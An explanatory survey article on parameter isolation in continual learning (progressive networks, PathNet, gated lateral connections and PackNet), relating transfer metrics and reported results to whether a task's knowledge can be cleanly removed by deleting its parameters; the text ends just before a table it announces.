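# Parameter isolation in continual learning and what it shows about removable knowledge

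## Catastrophic forgetting, parameter isolation and what removal requires

Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of tasks, or on data that change over time, and tries to keep what the model learned earlier. When a neural network trains on something new, its performance on older tasks tends to drop quickly and sharply, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Parameter isolation is one family of remedies, which reserves particular weights, units or modules for one task and shields them from training on other tasks.

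Parameter isolation was designed to let networks retain old tasks, but it also suggests a way to remove one. If everything a network has learned about a task is stored in that task's own parameters, an operator could remove the knowledge by deleting those parameters. That would be useful when a user withdraws their data or when the knowledge is dangerous. Whether it works depends on what counts as removal, and the usual measures in continual learning were not designed to test for that.

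### How a network loses its first task

A network that sorts images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, might learn to tell zeros from ones in task A and twos from threes in task B. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that reduce the error on the current examples. Once the data for task B replace the data for task A, errors on zeros and ones no longer affect these steps. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that the network forgets task A because the weights that matter for it change to meet the objectives of task B.

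Experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that the damage was severe, according to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024). Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that the many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. The network is large enough to hold both tasks, since it learns both if the examples of A and B arrive mixed together.

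*Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) measured the effect on a network with two hidden layers of 400 units. The network was trained on five tasks in order, each covering two of the ten digits, and then tested with all ten digits as possible answers. It classified 19.90% of the test images correctly, roughly the score of a network that gets the last two digits right and all the others wrong. A network trained at each stage on data from all tasks so far scored 97.94%.

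### Penalties, replay and isolation

*A continual learning survey* (De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues, 2019) sorts the remedies for catastrophic forgetting into regularization, replay and parameter isolation. The best-known regularization method is Kirkpatrick and colleagues' elastic weight consolidation. For each weight i, it adds a penalty of (λ/2) × F(i) × (θ(i) − θ_A(i))² to the loss on task B. Here θ_A(i) is the value of the weight after task A, F(i) estimates how much the weight matters to task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

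Replay methods mix stored or generated examples from old tasks into the training data for the new one. Replay works well, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that the store has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. *SPARS* (2026), a continual-learning framework, notes that strict memory or privacy limits can rule replay out.

Isolation gives each task different parameters "to prevent any possible forgetting", as De Lange and colleagues put it. Some methods enlarge the network, as progressive networks did in 2016 by adding a column of layers for each task. Others keep the size fixed and use a mask, a vector of zeros and ones (or values close to them) that switches weights, units or gradients on or off. Elastic weight consolidation only penalizes changes to important weights, whereas isolation stops training them.

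*Neural Networks Remember More* (2025) applies this grouping to large language models, and *SPARS* still uses it, with a fourth group for hybrids. Van de Ven and colleagues prefer six groups and place isolation under "context-dependent processing". Their label is useful because it indicates that most isolation methods depend on identifying the current context.

### Task labels and separate output layers

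Task-incremental learning supplies this knowledge. Tasks arrive one at a time with clear boundaries, and while the network trains on one task, it has little or no access to data from the others. At test time, every input x comes with a label t that identifies its task and therefore which parameters to use, so the network computes f(x, t) rather than f(x).

The most common use of the label is to pick an output layer. Each task has its own output layer, called a head, and all tasks may share the layers below. In the digit example, the head for task A can only output "zero" or "one", and the head for task B only "two" or "three". Isolation methods also use the label to pick a mask or a module.

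The task label makes the problem much easier. When van de Ven and Tolias gave their network the label and separate heads, plain sequential training scored 87.19% instead of 19.90%, though the network then had to choose between only two digits, so guessing would score 50%. Elastic weight consolidation reached 98.64%. A method that switched off a random subset of hidden units for each task reached 99.10%, but it isolates tasks only partially because the random subsets overlap. This method cannot run without the label, and elastic weight consolidation fails completely when the network has to work out the task for itself.

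De Lange and colleagues accept the criticism that separate heads hide the true difficulty of continual learning, but they used them because this let them compare existing methods without changing those methods much. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that when task labels are available, training a separate network for each task avoids forgetting entirely. The challenge in this setting is therefore to do better than separate networks, either by using what is learned on one task to improve performance on others or by using fewer resources.

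Van de Ven and colleagues point out that inferring the label from the input requires distinguishing between contexts that the network was never trained on together, which is the original difficulty again.

### Measuring transfer

The standard way to measure help and harm between tasks comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. Each time the network finishes a task, they test it on all T tasks. R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, and b(j) is the accuracy on task j of a network with random weights. Then:

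Backward transfer = [1/(T − 1)] × the sum, for i = 1 to T − 1, of R(T, i) − R(i, i)

Forward transfer = [1/(T − 1)] × the sum, for i = 2 to T, of R(i − 1, i) − b(i)

Backward transfer is the final accuracy on a task minus the accuracy just after the network learned it, so a large negative value indicates catastrophic forgetting. Forward transfer is the accuracy on a task just before the network trains on it minus the accuracy of a network with random weights. The following invented example has three tasks with two classes each.

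| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, b | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After task 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| After task 2 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| After task 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Backward transfer is [(0.70 − 0.95) + (0.85 − 0.93)] / 2 = −0.165. The network lost an average of 16.5 percentage points on the first two tasks. Forward transfer is [(0.55 − 0.50) + (0.60 − 0.50)] / 2 = 0.075.

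Under perfect isolation, the column for task 1 would read 0.95 throughout, and backward transfer would be exactly zero. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato got this result with a crude form of isolation, training a separate small network for each of twenty tasks built from rotated digits. Backward transfer was zero to two decimals whether they passed over the data once, twice or five times. For a single network trained on the tasks in sequence, it worsened from −0.08 with one pass to −0.40 with five. Yet the separate networks performed rather poorly despite forgetting nothing. Their average accuracy never rose above 0.67, against 0.89 for one network trained on all the data shuffled together. Each separate network had only a twentieth as many hidden units as the single one.

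The forward transfer formula suits isolation less well. It uses the model's score on a task before any training on that task, when the task's own head still has random weights, so that score will be near chance however useful the earlier layers have become. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected no significant positive forward transfer when tasks are identified only by number.

The other common measure looks instead at how quickly the network learns the new task. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021) used it in *Continual World*, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks:

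Forward transfer on task i = (AUC(i) − AUC_b(i)) / (1 − AUC_b(i))

AUC(i), the area under the learning curve, is the average performance on task i during training on it, on a scale from 0 to 1. AUC_b(i) is the same average for a reference network that learns only task i; *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the reference as training from scratch. Researchers in continual reinforcement learning now often use the measure, according to the review *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Suppose the accuracy on task 2 from the example above, averaged over each quarter of training, was as follows.

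| Training on task 2 | 1st quarter | 2nd quarter | 3rd quarter | 4th quarter | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| After task 1 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.82 |

Forward transfer on task 2 is (0.82 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.40, which means that training on task 1 closed 40% of the gap between the reference and a perfect score. The first formula gives only 0.05 for the same network and task, so figures from the two measures are not comparable. The second measure can be negative but never exceeds 1, and Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on the settings of the learning algorithm.

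### Protection, clean deletion and containment

Removing task A involves three separate requirements. Their names here are working labels rather than established terms.

Protection means later training does not change how the network performs an earlier task. Clean deletion means removing one task's parameters leaves performance on all other tasks unchanged. Containment means what the network learned from a task's data is stored only in that task's parameters, so deleting them removes all of it.

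A model with one weight per task shows that the first can hold while the other two fail. Task A is to output 2x for an input x. Training sets A's weight to 2 and then freezes it. Task B is to output 3x, and the model computes B's answer by adding a new weight times x to A's output. Training sets the new weight to 1.

Task A is perfectly protected, since the model still answers 2x on it and always will. But if A's weight is deleted, the model outputs x on task B instead of 3x, so the deletion is not clean. Containment fails too, because the surviving weight is 1 only because A's weight was 2; without task A it would have been 3. Anyone who knows that B's rule was 3x can subtract the surviving weight from 3 and recover the rule for A.

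The same thing can happen in a real network whenever a new module takes its input from frozen old ones.

Clean deletion can also hold without containment. Suppose task B has its own weight, but that weight starts as a copy of A's, at 2, and training stops at 2.5, halfway to the target of 3. Deleting A's weight does nothing to task B. But the same amount of training from zero would have left B's weight at 1.5, and the difference comes from A's data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato allowed this kind of inheritance in their experiment with twenty separate networks, where each new network could start as a clone of the previous one. Backward transfer cannot detect the inheritance, because it only measures performance on old tasks after later training.

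Transfer causes both failures. Suppose learning task A makes the finished network better at task B, and we then delete A's parameters. If B's gain disappears, the deletion was not clean. If the gain stays, the network still contains something from A's data. The only transfer that avoids this problem speeds up the learning of B without changing the end result. Separate networks with fresh random weights meet all three requirements, but, as van de Ven and colleagues observe, no task can then help another.

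### Exact unlearning

Machine unlearning, the field that studies how to remove the influence of training data from a model, has a formal standard for success. Let D be the training data, F the part of D to forget, and D∖F the rest. Train is the training procedure, and Unlearn is a procedure that takes the trained model and F and returns a new model. Unlearning is exact if, for every D and every F within it,

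Unlearn(Train(D), F) =_d Train(D∖F)

where =_d means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The comparison is between distributions because training is random: two runs on identical data start from different weights and end at different ones. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) credits the definition to a 2019 paper by Ginart and colleagues, and Liu, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning*, brought it to networks that learn tasks in sequence.

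The copied weight fails this test because deletion leaves it at 2.5, while retraining without task A would have given 1.5. Exact unlearning can therefore conflict with clean deletion, because it requires removing any part of task B's performance that came from task A.

Meeting the standard is also not the same as making the network bad at the deleted task. Liu and colleagues give the case of a remaining task that helps with the deleted one. A network that had never seen the deleted task would then do better than chance on it, so random answers would reveal the deletion. They add that a model that ignores its data and always returns the same output trivially meets the definition, so exactness is useful only if the model also performs well on the remaining tasks.

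In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) point out that a model retrained without the deleted examples may still get them right, because it can generalise from similar ones in the remaining data. They call removing the influence of particular examples "untraining", and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour. Containment, as defined above, concerns a task's data, so it belongs with untraining. It does not ensure that a dangerous ability is absent if the model also learned that ability from other data.

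Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, worry about the opposite error. A model trained on an unauthorised dataset of mathematical reasoning might stop answering the questions in it but keep the general skill it gained from them. The model would then pass a removal test that used only those questions.

Yoon and colleagues say that exact unlearning is rarely attainable for large models, so most work settles for a model that is approximately indistinguishable from a retrained one. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a research competition, explains that the only known exact approach for non-convex models, which include deep neural networks, is to retrain all or part of the model from scratch. Isolation is attractive because it can limit this retraining. If the data to forget influenced only one component, only that component has to be discarded, but isolation saves nothing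 if the data influenced every component.

Parameter isolation alone does not show which of these situations a network is in. It was designed to protect old tasks from new training, and whether it also helps remove knowledge remains to be tested.

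## 2016: progressive networks add a column for each task

Like the one-weight model above, progressive networks freeze what was learned on earlier tasks and build on it, but they do this with whole networks. Each task gets a new network, called a column, which takes input from the earlier columns but cannot change them. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the design in *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016) and tested it on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

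The usual way to reuse a trained network is fine-tuning, which continues its training on a new task. Rusu and colleagues objected that fine-tuning destroys what the network had learned before. An engineer could save a copy before each new task, but after five tasks there would be five copies, and it is unclear which would be the best starting point for the sixth. A progressive network keeps all five as columns and lets the new task's column draw on each of them.

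### How the columns connect

Training starts with a single column, an ordinary multilayer network, on task 1. Once it has converged, its weights are permanently frozen. Task 2 gets a second column with random initial weights. Each layer after the first in this column takes input from the preceding layer in both columns. The connections between columns are called lateral connections. Training on task 2 adjusts only the second column's own weights and the lateral connections leading into it. The third column takes input from both earlier columns, and each later column takes input from all those before it.

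For layer i of column k, the computation is:

h(i, k) = f( W(i, k) × h(i − 1, k) + the sum, for j = 1 to k − 1, of U(i, k, j) × h(i − 1, j) )

Here h(i, k) is the list of activations, or unit outputs, in that layer. W holds the column's own weights, U(i, k, j) holds the lateral weights from column j, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose each layer has one unit. Column 2's lower unit outputs 0.5 and its own weight is 2, which contributes 1. Column 1's lower unit outputs 3 and the lateral weight is −0.2, which contributes −0.6. The new unit outputs their sum, 0.4. If the lateral weight were zero, the new unit would receive nothing directly from column 1.

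In the equation, column 1's activations contain no term from column 2, and its weights are frozen, so adding columns does not change its output for a given input. The task label determines which column's output is used. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Progress & Compress* that freezing also prevents a column from improving when something learned on a later task would help with an earlier one.

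In their experiments, Rusu and colleagues replaced the plain lateral weights with small networks called adapters:

h(i, k) = f( W(i, k) × h(i − 1, k) + U(i, k) × f( V(i, k) × α × h(i − 1, all earlier columns) ) )

The adapter joins the activations of all earlier columns into one long list and multiplies it by α, a learned number that starts at 1, 0.1 or 0.01 and corrects for differences in scale. V then compresses the list to the width of a single column, and U passes the result to the new layer.

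### Transfer between games

Rusu and colleagues trained progressive networks on three groups of games. The first consisted of altered versions of the Atari game Pong, with added noise, a different background, a zoomed picture or a flipped screen. The second used three Atari games (Pong, River Raid and Seaquest) as sources and twelve others as targets. The third was Labyrinth, a set of 3D mazes in which the player collects good items and avoids bad ones.

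Their transfer score is the area under a network's learning curve on the target game, as a percentage of the area for a single column trained only on that game. In the worked example above, where the areas were 0.82 and 0.70, the score would be 117%, while the formula of Wołczyk and colleagues gave 0.40. Unlike that formula, the percentage has no upper limit, and it can become very large when the single column hardly learns.

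That network trained from scratch is baseline 1. The other three are a pretrained column with only its output layer retrained, a pretrained column with every layer fine-tuned, and a two-column network whose first column was random and frozen. Each cell below gives the mean score, then the median, in percent.

| Network | Pong variants | Atari | Labyrinth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline 1: trained from scratch | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
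| Baseline 2: output layer retrained | 35 / 7 | 41 / 21 | 88 / 85 |
| Baseline 3: fully fine-tuned | 181 / 160 | 133 / 110 | 235 / 112 |
| Baseline 4: random first column | 134 / 131 | 96 / 95 | 185 / 108 |
| Progressive, 2 columns | 209 / 169 | 132 / 112 | 491 / 115 |
| Progressive, 3 columns | 222 / 183 | 140 / 111 | – |
| Progressive, 4 columns | – | 141 / 116 | – |

On Pong, progressive networks beat fine-tuning on both mean and median. But a random first column, which holds no knowledge of any game, raised the score by about a third, so some of the progressive networks' gain probably comes from their extra size.

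Atari is the harder test because the games have little in common. With two columns, progressive networks and fine-tuning performed about equally. Adding more columns raised the mean transfer score to 141%, but the median barely changed. But progressive networks showed positive transfer on 8 of the 12 target games and negative transfer on two, while fine-tuning helped on only five. For example, fine-tuning a network trained on Seaquest slowed its learning of Gopher, while a progressive network was not slowed in the same way.

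On Labyrinth, progressive networks have a mean score of 491% but a median of 115%, compared with a median of 112% for fine-tuning. A few mazes must raise the mean. Rusu and colleagues report that all the networks learned the simple mazes quickly and that the baselines struggled on the complex ones. Those conditions can make a ratio of learning curves very large.

All these scores average the best 3 of 25 runs, which differed in random seed and training settings, so a typical run may be much worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes an experiment in which one algorithm was run ten times with only the random seed changed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed significantly. The paper warns that reporting the top few runs could mislead. In *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*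 (Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano, 2024), which averaged results over ten seeds, progressive networks transferred less than fine-tuning on both of the paper's Atari sequences.

Rusu and colleagues describe the transfer as "comparable (if not slightly better)" to that of fine-tuning, and the medians roughly support this. The clear advantage of progressive networks was that they achieved this transfer without forgetting anything.

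### Which old features the new columns used

Because the old columns stay intact, an experimenter can check how much a new column depends on them. Rusu and colleagues did this by adding random noise to one layer of one column and increasing it until the game score halved. If halving the score takes a noise variance of 0.5 in column 1 but 1.5 in column 2, the network is three times as sensitive to column 1, which then accounts for 75% of the sensitivity in that layer.

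This was too slow to repeat for every network, so they mostly used a shortcut based on Fisher information, the same quantity that estimates a weight's importance in elastic weight consolidation. Here it applies to activations instead of weights. For feature m in layer i of column k:

F(i, k, m) = the average of [∂ log π / ∂h(i, k, m)]²

AFS(i, k, m) = F(i, k, m) / the sum of F(i, j, m) over all columns j

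The policy π gives the probability of each action, so F is large when a small change in the feature would noticeably change what the player does. The average is over situations that arise when the trained network plays the target game, with activations rescaled so that layers are comparable. Average Fisher sensitivity (AFS), summed over all the features in a layer, gives a score for that layer of the column. On the Pong variants, AFS gave results very similar to those of the noise test.

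The scores for Pong made sense given how the games differed. When the task changed from normal to horizontally flipped Pong, the new column reused the old visual layers but had to relearn the layer that turns positions into actions. For the zoomed version, it reused the lowest visual layer and learned new features above it. Reuse also depended on the order of the tasks. A column that learned Noisy Pong after the normal game needed some new low-level filters, whereas one that learned the normal game after Noisy Pong could reuse all of the old column's visual layers.

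On Atari, Rusu and colleagues compared sensitivity with transfer across 72 three-column networks. Transfer was best when the new column relied partly on old features and supplemented them with new ones. It was worst when the new column depended entirely on old visual features and learned none of its own. Rusu and colleagues suggest that in these cases the old features may lead training quickly to a poor solution that it then cannot leave, or may be just good enough for a mediocre strategy, so that the player stops exploring.

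Clean deletion is unlikely, because the networks with the best transfer still used their old columns while they played. Later work on deletion requests had to deal with this problem.

### How fast the network grows

Suppose there are K columns of equal width. At each hidden layer above the first, every column needs its own block of weights, which makes K blocks. Every pair of columns also needs one lateral block, because the later column takes input from the earlier one. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each of these layers has K(K + 1)/2 blocks in total.

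| Columns | Own blocks | Lateral blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 66 | 78 |
| 50 | 50 | 1,225 | 1,275 |

Separate networks would need only the blocks in the second column of the table. With 12 tasks, a progressive network is therefore 6.5 times as large at these layers, and all of the extra blocks are there to allow transfer between tasks.

U has a fixed size, but V takes input from every earlier column, so it grows by one block with each new column. Rusu and colleagues' statement that adapters keep the number of lateral weights close to the size of the first column therefore holds only for U. If all columns have the same width, the adapter for column k needs k blocks, one more than the plain lateral connections it replaces. Accordingly, the appendix to their paper says that the number of parameters grows quadratically, while the number of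 units grows only linearly.

Rusu and colleagues also looked at how much of this capacity the networks used. As the number of columns rose from two to four, the Atari networks relied on a smaller proportion of the features in the old columns, and the features in the newest column mattered less too. They concluded that an engineer could prune many of the lateral connections and perhaps contain the quadratic growth. This is plausible, but low sensitivity only suggests that a connection is dispensable, and they did not prune the networks and measure the result. Tests with up to four columns are also limited evidence of what would happen with fifty.

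A simpler approach is to make later columns smaller. In *Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets*, Rusu, Večerík and colleagues (2016) trained a wide recurrent column to control a simulated robot arm, then added a narrow column for the real arm. The first column had 299,000 parameters and the second had 37,000, including its lateral connections. On the real arm, a network trained from scratch earned no reward. The progressive network learned to reach the target in about four hours of robot time, and a wider second column did not speed this up. However, the task was the same in simulation and reality, so the second column had little new to learn.

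Other researchers changed the design to limit this growth. Malagón and colleagues gave each new module only the proposed actions of earlier modules as input, not their hidden layers, so a module's size does not depend on how many came before it and total size grows linearly. Schwarz and colleagues kept the lateral connections but used just two columns. One column learns the new task, and the other, the "knowledge base", then learns to imitate it. Elastic weight consolidation protects what the knowledge base already contains. This stops the growth, but all the old tasks share weights again, so none has a separate column to delete.

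Model growth remains an objection to parameter isolation in general. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that giving every task its own model replaces the problem of forgetting with one of ever-growing storage and computation.

### PathNet: choosing paths through fixed modules

*PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017), also from DeepMind, fixes the network's size in advance. Each layer contains 10 to 20 small modules, and a path uses only a few modules in each layer. The algorithm starts with 64 random paths, trains them on the task and compares their scores. Copies of better paths, with small random changes, replace worse ones until most paths use the same modules. The algorithm then freezes the modules on the best path and resets all the others to random weights before the next task. New paths can include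 frozen modules but cannot change them, which gives the old task the same protection as a frozen column.

On Atari, the average area under PathNet's learning curve was 1.33 times that of training from scratch, compared with 1.16 times for fine-tuning. In Labyrinth the averages were 1.26 and 1.00, but PathNet's lead came from one pair of games with a ratio of 2.95. The other five pairs averaged 0.93, slightly worse than training from scratch. The Atari comparison also favoured PathNet because Fernando and colleagues chose its best runs from 243 settings and the baselines' best runs from only 45. Their experiments stopped after two tasks, so they do not show how soon frozen paths would use up the available modules.

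### Smaller lateral connections with gates

Robotics researchers still build on progressive columns. In *A Continual Learning Framework for Adaptive Control of Modular Soft Robots*, Kushawaha, Nazeer and colleagues (2026) gave each configuration of a soft robot its own column. If someone detaches a module, the controller can return to an earlier column without retraining.

Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka (2026), in *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts*, reduced the number of weights in the lateral connections. For layers of width d, a full lateral block has d² weights. They replaced it with the product of a d × r matrix and an r × d matrix, which together have 2rd weights, where the rank r is much smaller than d.

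They trained 12 columns with 400 units in each hidden layer. With a rank of 8, chosen here for illustration, each lateral block would shrink from 160,000 weights to 6,400, and the 66 lateral blocks at one layer would shrink from 10.6 million weights to 0.4 million. The columns' own blocks at that layer have 1.9 million weights in total. The number of lateral blocks would still grow quadratically with the number of columns, but at this rank the lateral weights would outnumber the columns' own only with more than 51 columns.

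Each lateral connection also has a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its signal. Training can push the gate towards 0 if an earlier column is unhelpful. On 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, the gated low-rank network succeeded in 97.8% of attempts on average, against 77.4% for a standard progressive network and 90.3% for separate policies. The standard network's average is low because it never succeeded on two tasks, assembly and shelf placement. On the other ten it averaged 92.9%, slightly better than the separate policies' 90.7%. Kushawaha and colleagues attribute such failures to irrelevant signals from earlier columns, which fits the Atari evidence that old features can hinder learning. However, the averages cover only three seeds, and the gated network differs from the standard one in both gates and rank, so it is unclear which change helped.

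The same design gives a simple measure of how much a new column borrows. Let c(j) be the total strength of the gated signals from earlier column j, added up over the layers, and c(0) the strength of the new column's own signals. Then:

Transfer share of column j = c(j) / [c(0) + the sum of c over all earlier columns]

When a real robot arm learned to close a box, 80% of the signal came through lateral connections, with 53% from five skills learned earlier on the same arm and 27% from columns trained in simulation. When the task was to pick up a can in simulation, the share from columns trained in a different simulator fell from 42% to 25% as the number of demonstrations rose from 10 to 50.

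The transfer share measures how strong a signal is, not how much it affects the robot's actions, so average Fisher sensitivity is closer to what an operator would want to know before deleting a column. Neither measure can establish containment, because the old column can help shape the new column's own weights before a gate closes late in training and leaves the transfer share near zero.

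## 2017: PackNet prunes, freezes and reuses weights

PathNet kept the network at a fixed size by dividing it into modules, and PackNet does the same with individual weights, which are much smaller units. Research on compressing networks had shown that more than half of a trained network's weights can be set to zero, or pruned, with little loss of accuracy after some retraining. *PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) gave the freed weights to new tasks instead of discarding them.

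### The cycle

They started with VGG-16, a large image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Each task then goes through four steps:

1. Train all the free weights on the task. Frozen weights from earlier tasks take part in the computation but do not change.
2. In each layer, rank the task's own weights by absolute size and set the smallest 50% or 75% to zero.
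3. Retrain the surviving weights on the same task, usually for half as long as in step 1, to recover the accuracy lost to pruning.
4. Freeze the survivors permanently and hand the zeroed weights to the next task.

Mallya and Lazebnik illustrate this with a 25-weight filter, a small grid of weights that a network slides across an image. The network trains all 25 weights on task 1, and pruning 60% of them leaves 10 for that task. It then trains the 15 freed weights on task 2, and pruning a third of those leaves 10 for task 2. The remaining 5 are used for task 3.

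A weight first used by one task is also used by every later task. In the example, task 1 runs on 10 weights, task 2 on 20 and task 3 on all 25. PackNet can therefore store one number per weight, identifying the task that first used it, instead of a separate mask for each task. To run task n, it switches off every weight with a number above n. Storing these numbers for N tasks takes log₂(N) bits per weight. Four tasks need 2 bits on top of the 32 that hold the weight itself, which makes the network one sixteenth larger.

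The rule also makes later tasks depend on earlier ones, so only the newest task's weights could go without disturbing any other task.

### Why biases stay frozen and each task needs its own pass

Besides its weights, a network learns biases, which are constants added to each unit's input. Batch normalisation also rescales activations using a running mean and variance, plus a learned gain and bias. PackNet shares all these values across tasks, so if training on pictures of cars changed them, the network's answers on ImageNet would change too, even if every ImageNet weight stayed the same.

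Mallya and Lazebnik froze PackNet's biases and batch-normalisation values after the first round of pruning and retraining, which takes less storage than keeping a separate set for each task. Using separate biases changed the average error on the added tasks by at most 0.1 percentage points. Separate batch-normalisation values improved accuracy, but Mallya and Lazebnik preferred the simpler design.

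PackNet cannot handle all tasks in one pass, because the same unit has to give different outputs for different tasks. Suppose a unit receives −1 through task 1's weights and +3 through the weights that task 2 added. The unit replaces negative numbers with zero, so it should output 0 for task 1. Task 2 uses both sets of weights, so for that task it should output 2. A pass with all the weights active produces 2, and the next layer cannot recover the 0. Getting both answers requires running the network twice, with a different task label each time.

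### The budget for VGG-16

The layers that PackNet prunes in VGG-16 hold about 134 million weights. Pruning half of them after training on ImageNet frees 67 million. PackNet trains all 67 million on the first added task, keeps a quarter (16.75 million) and frees the other 50.25 million for later tasks. It keeps a quarter of those, about 12.6 million, for the second added task.

In general, let P be the number of weights, p the fraction pruned after the first task and q the fraction pruned after each added task. Every added task multiplies the free pool by q, so:

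Free before added task n = P × p × q^(n − 1)

Kept by added task n = P × p × q^(n − 1) × (1 − q)

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.75, the nth added task keeps 16.75 million × 0.75^(n − 1) weights. All figures in the table are in millions.

| Added task | Frozen weights it inherits | Free weights it can train | Weights it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 67.0 | 67.0 | 16.75 |
| 2nd | 83.8 | 50.3 | 12.56 |
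| 3rd | 96.3 | 37.7 | 9.42 |
| 5th | 112.8 | 21.2 | 5.30 |
| 10th | 129.0 | 5.0 | 1.26 |
| 20th | 133.7 | 0.3 | 0.07 |

In theory the pool of free weights never runs out, but the tenth added task keeps less than a tenth as many weights as the first. Later tasks also use more weights in total, but nearly all of them are frozen.

Pruning more of each task's weights slows the decline. When Mallya and Lazebnik pruned 90% of the first added task's weights, the error on cars rose from 15.75% to 17.84%, and the errors on birds and flowers rose by only about half a point. This left the task with 6.7 million weights, 5% of the network. Pruning every later task at the same ratio would leave the tenth with 2.6 million weights instead of 1.26 million. But they tried this ratio only on the first added task, which had the most free weights to choose from.

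An engineer could also divide the free weights equally among the tasks. With three tasks to add, the first would keep a third of the free weights, the second would keep half of the remainder, and the third would keep the rest. This requires knowing the number of tasks in advance, and Malagón and colleagues object that a continually learning agent may face a variable or unknown number. A bad allocation is hard to correct because frozen weights never return to the free pool. Meinert and colleagues find the same limit in a recent spiking network, which returns redundant new neurons to a fixed pool but freezes the ones it keeps.

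### Accuracy against separate networks

Mallya and Lazebnik trained the ImageNet network on three small datasets of birds, cars and flowers, one after another, in all six possible orders. They compared PackNet with three alternatives. The separate-networks approach fine-tunes a copy of the ImageNet network for each task. The classifier-only baseline freezes the ImageNet network and trains only a new output layer. Learning without Forgetting lets every weight change, but trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs for the old tasks on the new images.

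The table shows the percentage of images for which the network's top answer was wrong. The two PackNet columns differ in how much of the ImageNet network Mallya and Lazebnik pruned at the start; they pruned 75% after each added task in both cases.

| | Separate networks | PackNet, 75% | PackNet, 50% | Learning without Forgetting | Classifier only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 30.87 | 29.33 | 39.23 | 28.42 |
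| Birds | 22.57 | 24.95 | 25.72 | 30.42 | 36.76 |
| Cars | 13.97 | 15.75 | 18.08 | 22.97 | 56.42 |
| Flowers | 8.65 | 9.75 | 10.09 | 15.21 | 20.50 |
| Total size | 2,173 MB | 595 MB | 595 MB | 562 MB | 562 MB |

Under Learning without Forgetting, the ImageNet error grew with every added task and ended almost 11 points higher. PackNet lost 0.9 or 2.5 points on ImageNet, depending on how much of the network it pruned to make room for new tasks, and lost nothing as those tasks were added. Pruning more at the start lowered ImageNet accuracy but raised accuracy on the new tasks. PackNet then came within 2.4 points of separate networks on the new tasks, at about a quarter of their combined size.

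PackNet's lead over Learning without Forgetting has not held everywhere. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained both on ten radar signal classification tasks, with five passes over each task's data. PackNet lost nothing on earlier tasks but finished with an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of 58.9 out of 100. Learning without Forgetting lost 11 points on earlier tasks and still reached 67.0. With a single pass, the scores were close, at 51.4 for PackNet and 52.8 for Learning without Forgetting. Ten tasks strain a fixed pool of weights far more than the three in the 2017 experiment did, so retaining earlier tasks perfectly mattered less than having the capacity to learn each task well.

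PackNet also worked on a large second task. Places365 has 1.8 million pictures of scenes, more than ImageNet. PackNet added it to a network pruned by 75% and had an error of 46.99% on it, against 46.35% for a separate network. A network trained on both datasets together had a slightly lower error on Places365, 45.98%, but its ImageNet error was 33.49%, compared with PackNet's 30.87%. PackNet trained on Places365 for only 10 passes, while the other two networks had 60 to 90.

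VGG-16 is known to have many redundant weights, so Mallya and Lazebnik repeated the three-task experiment on two more compact networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Pruning half the weights raised the ImageNet error by less than half a point on either network. On flowers, PackNet had a lower error than the separate networks, with 7.10% against 8.50% on ResNet-50. Mallya and Lazebnik suggested that a full network overfits such a small dataset. But in *Piggyback*, a later paper on learned masks, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) reduced the separate ResNet-50's error on flowers to 3.44%, about half of PackNet's, so the earlier advantage probably came from a poorly trained baseline.

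### The cost of arriving late

Tasks did worse the later they were added, as expected given the budget of free weights. The error on cars was 16.00% when they came first among the added tasks, 18.34% when they came second and 19.91% when they came third. Across the three datasets, error was about 3 percentage points higher on average when a task was added third instead of first. Mallya and Lazebnik advise adding the hardest or least related task first if the order can be chosen.

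The effect was larger with five added tasks. Mallya and colleagues added birds, cars, flowers, paintings and sketches in that order, and then in reverse. On VGG-16, error was 4 percentage points higher for sketches and 7 points higher for birds when they were added last instead of first. Flowers came third both times, and their error barely changed (10.33% and 10.25%). The table gives the error on birds for three networks.

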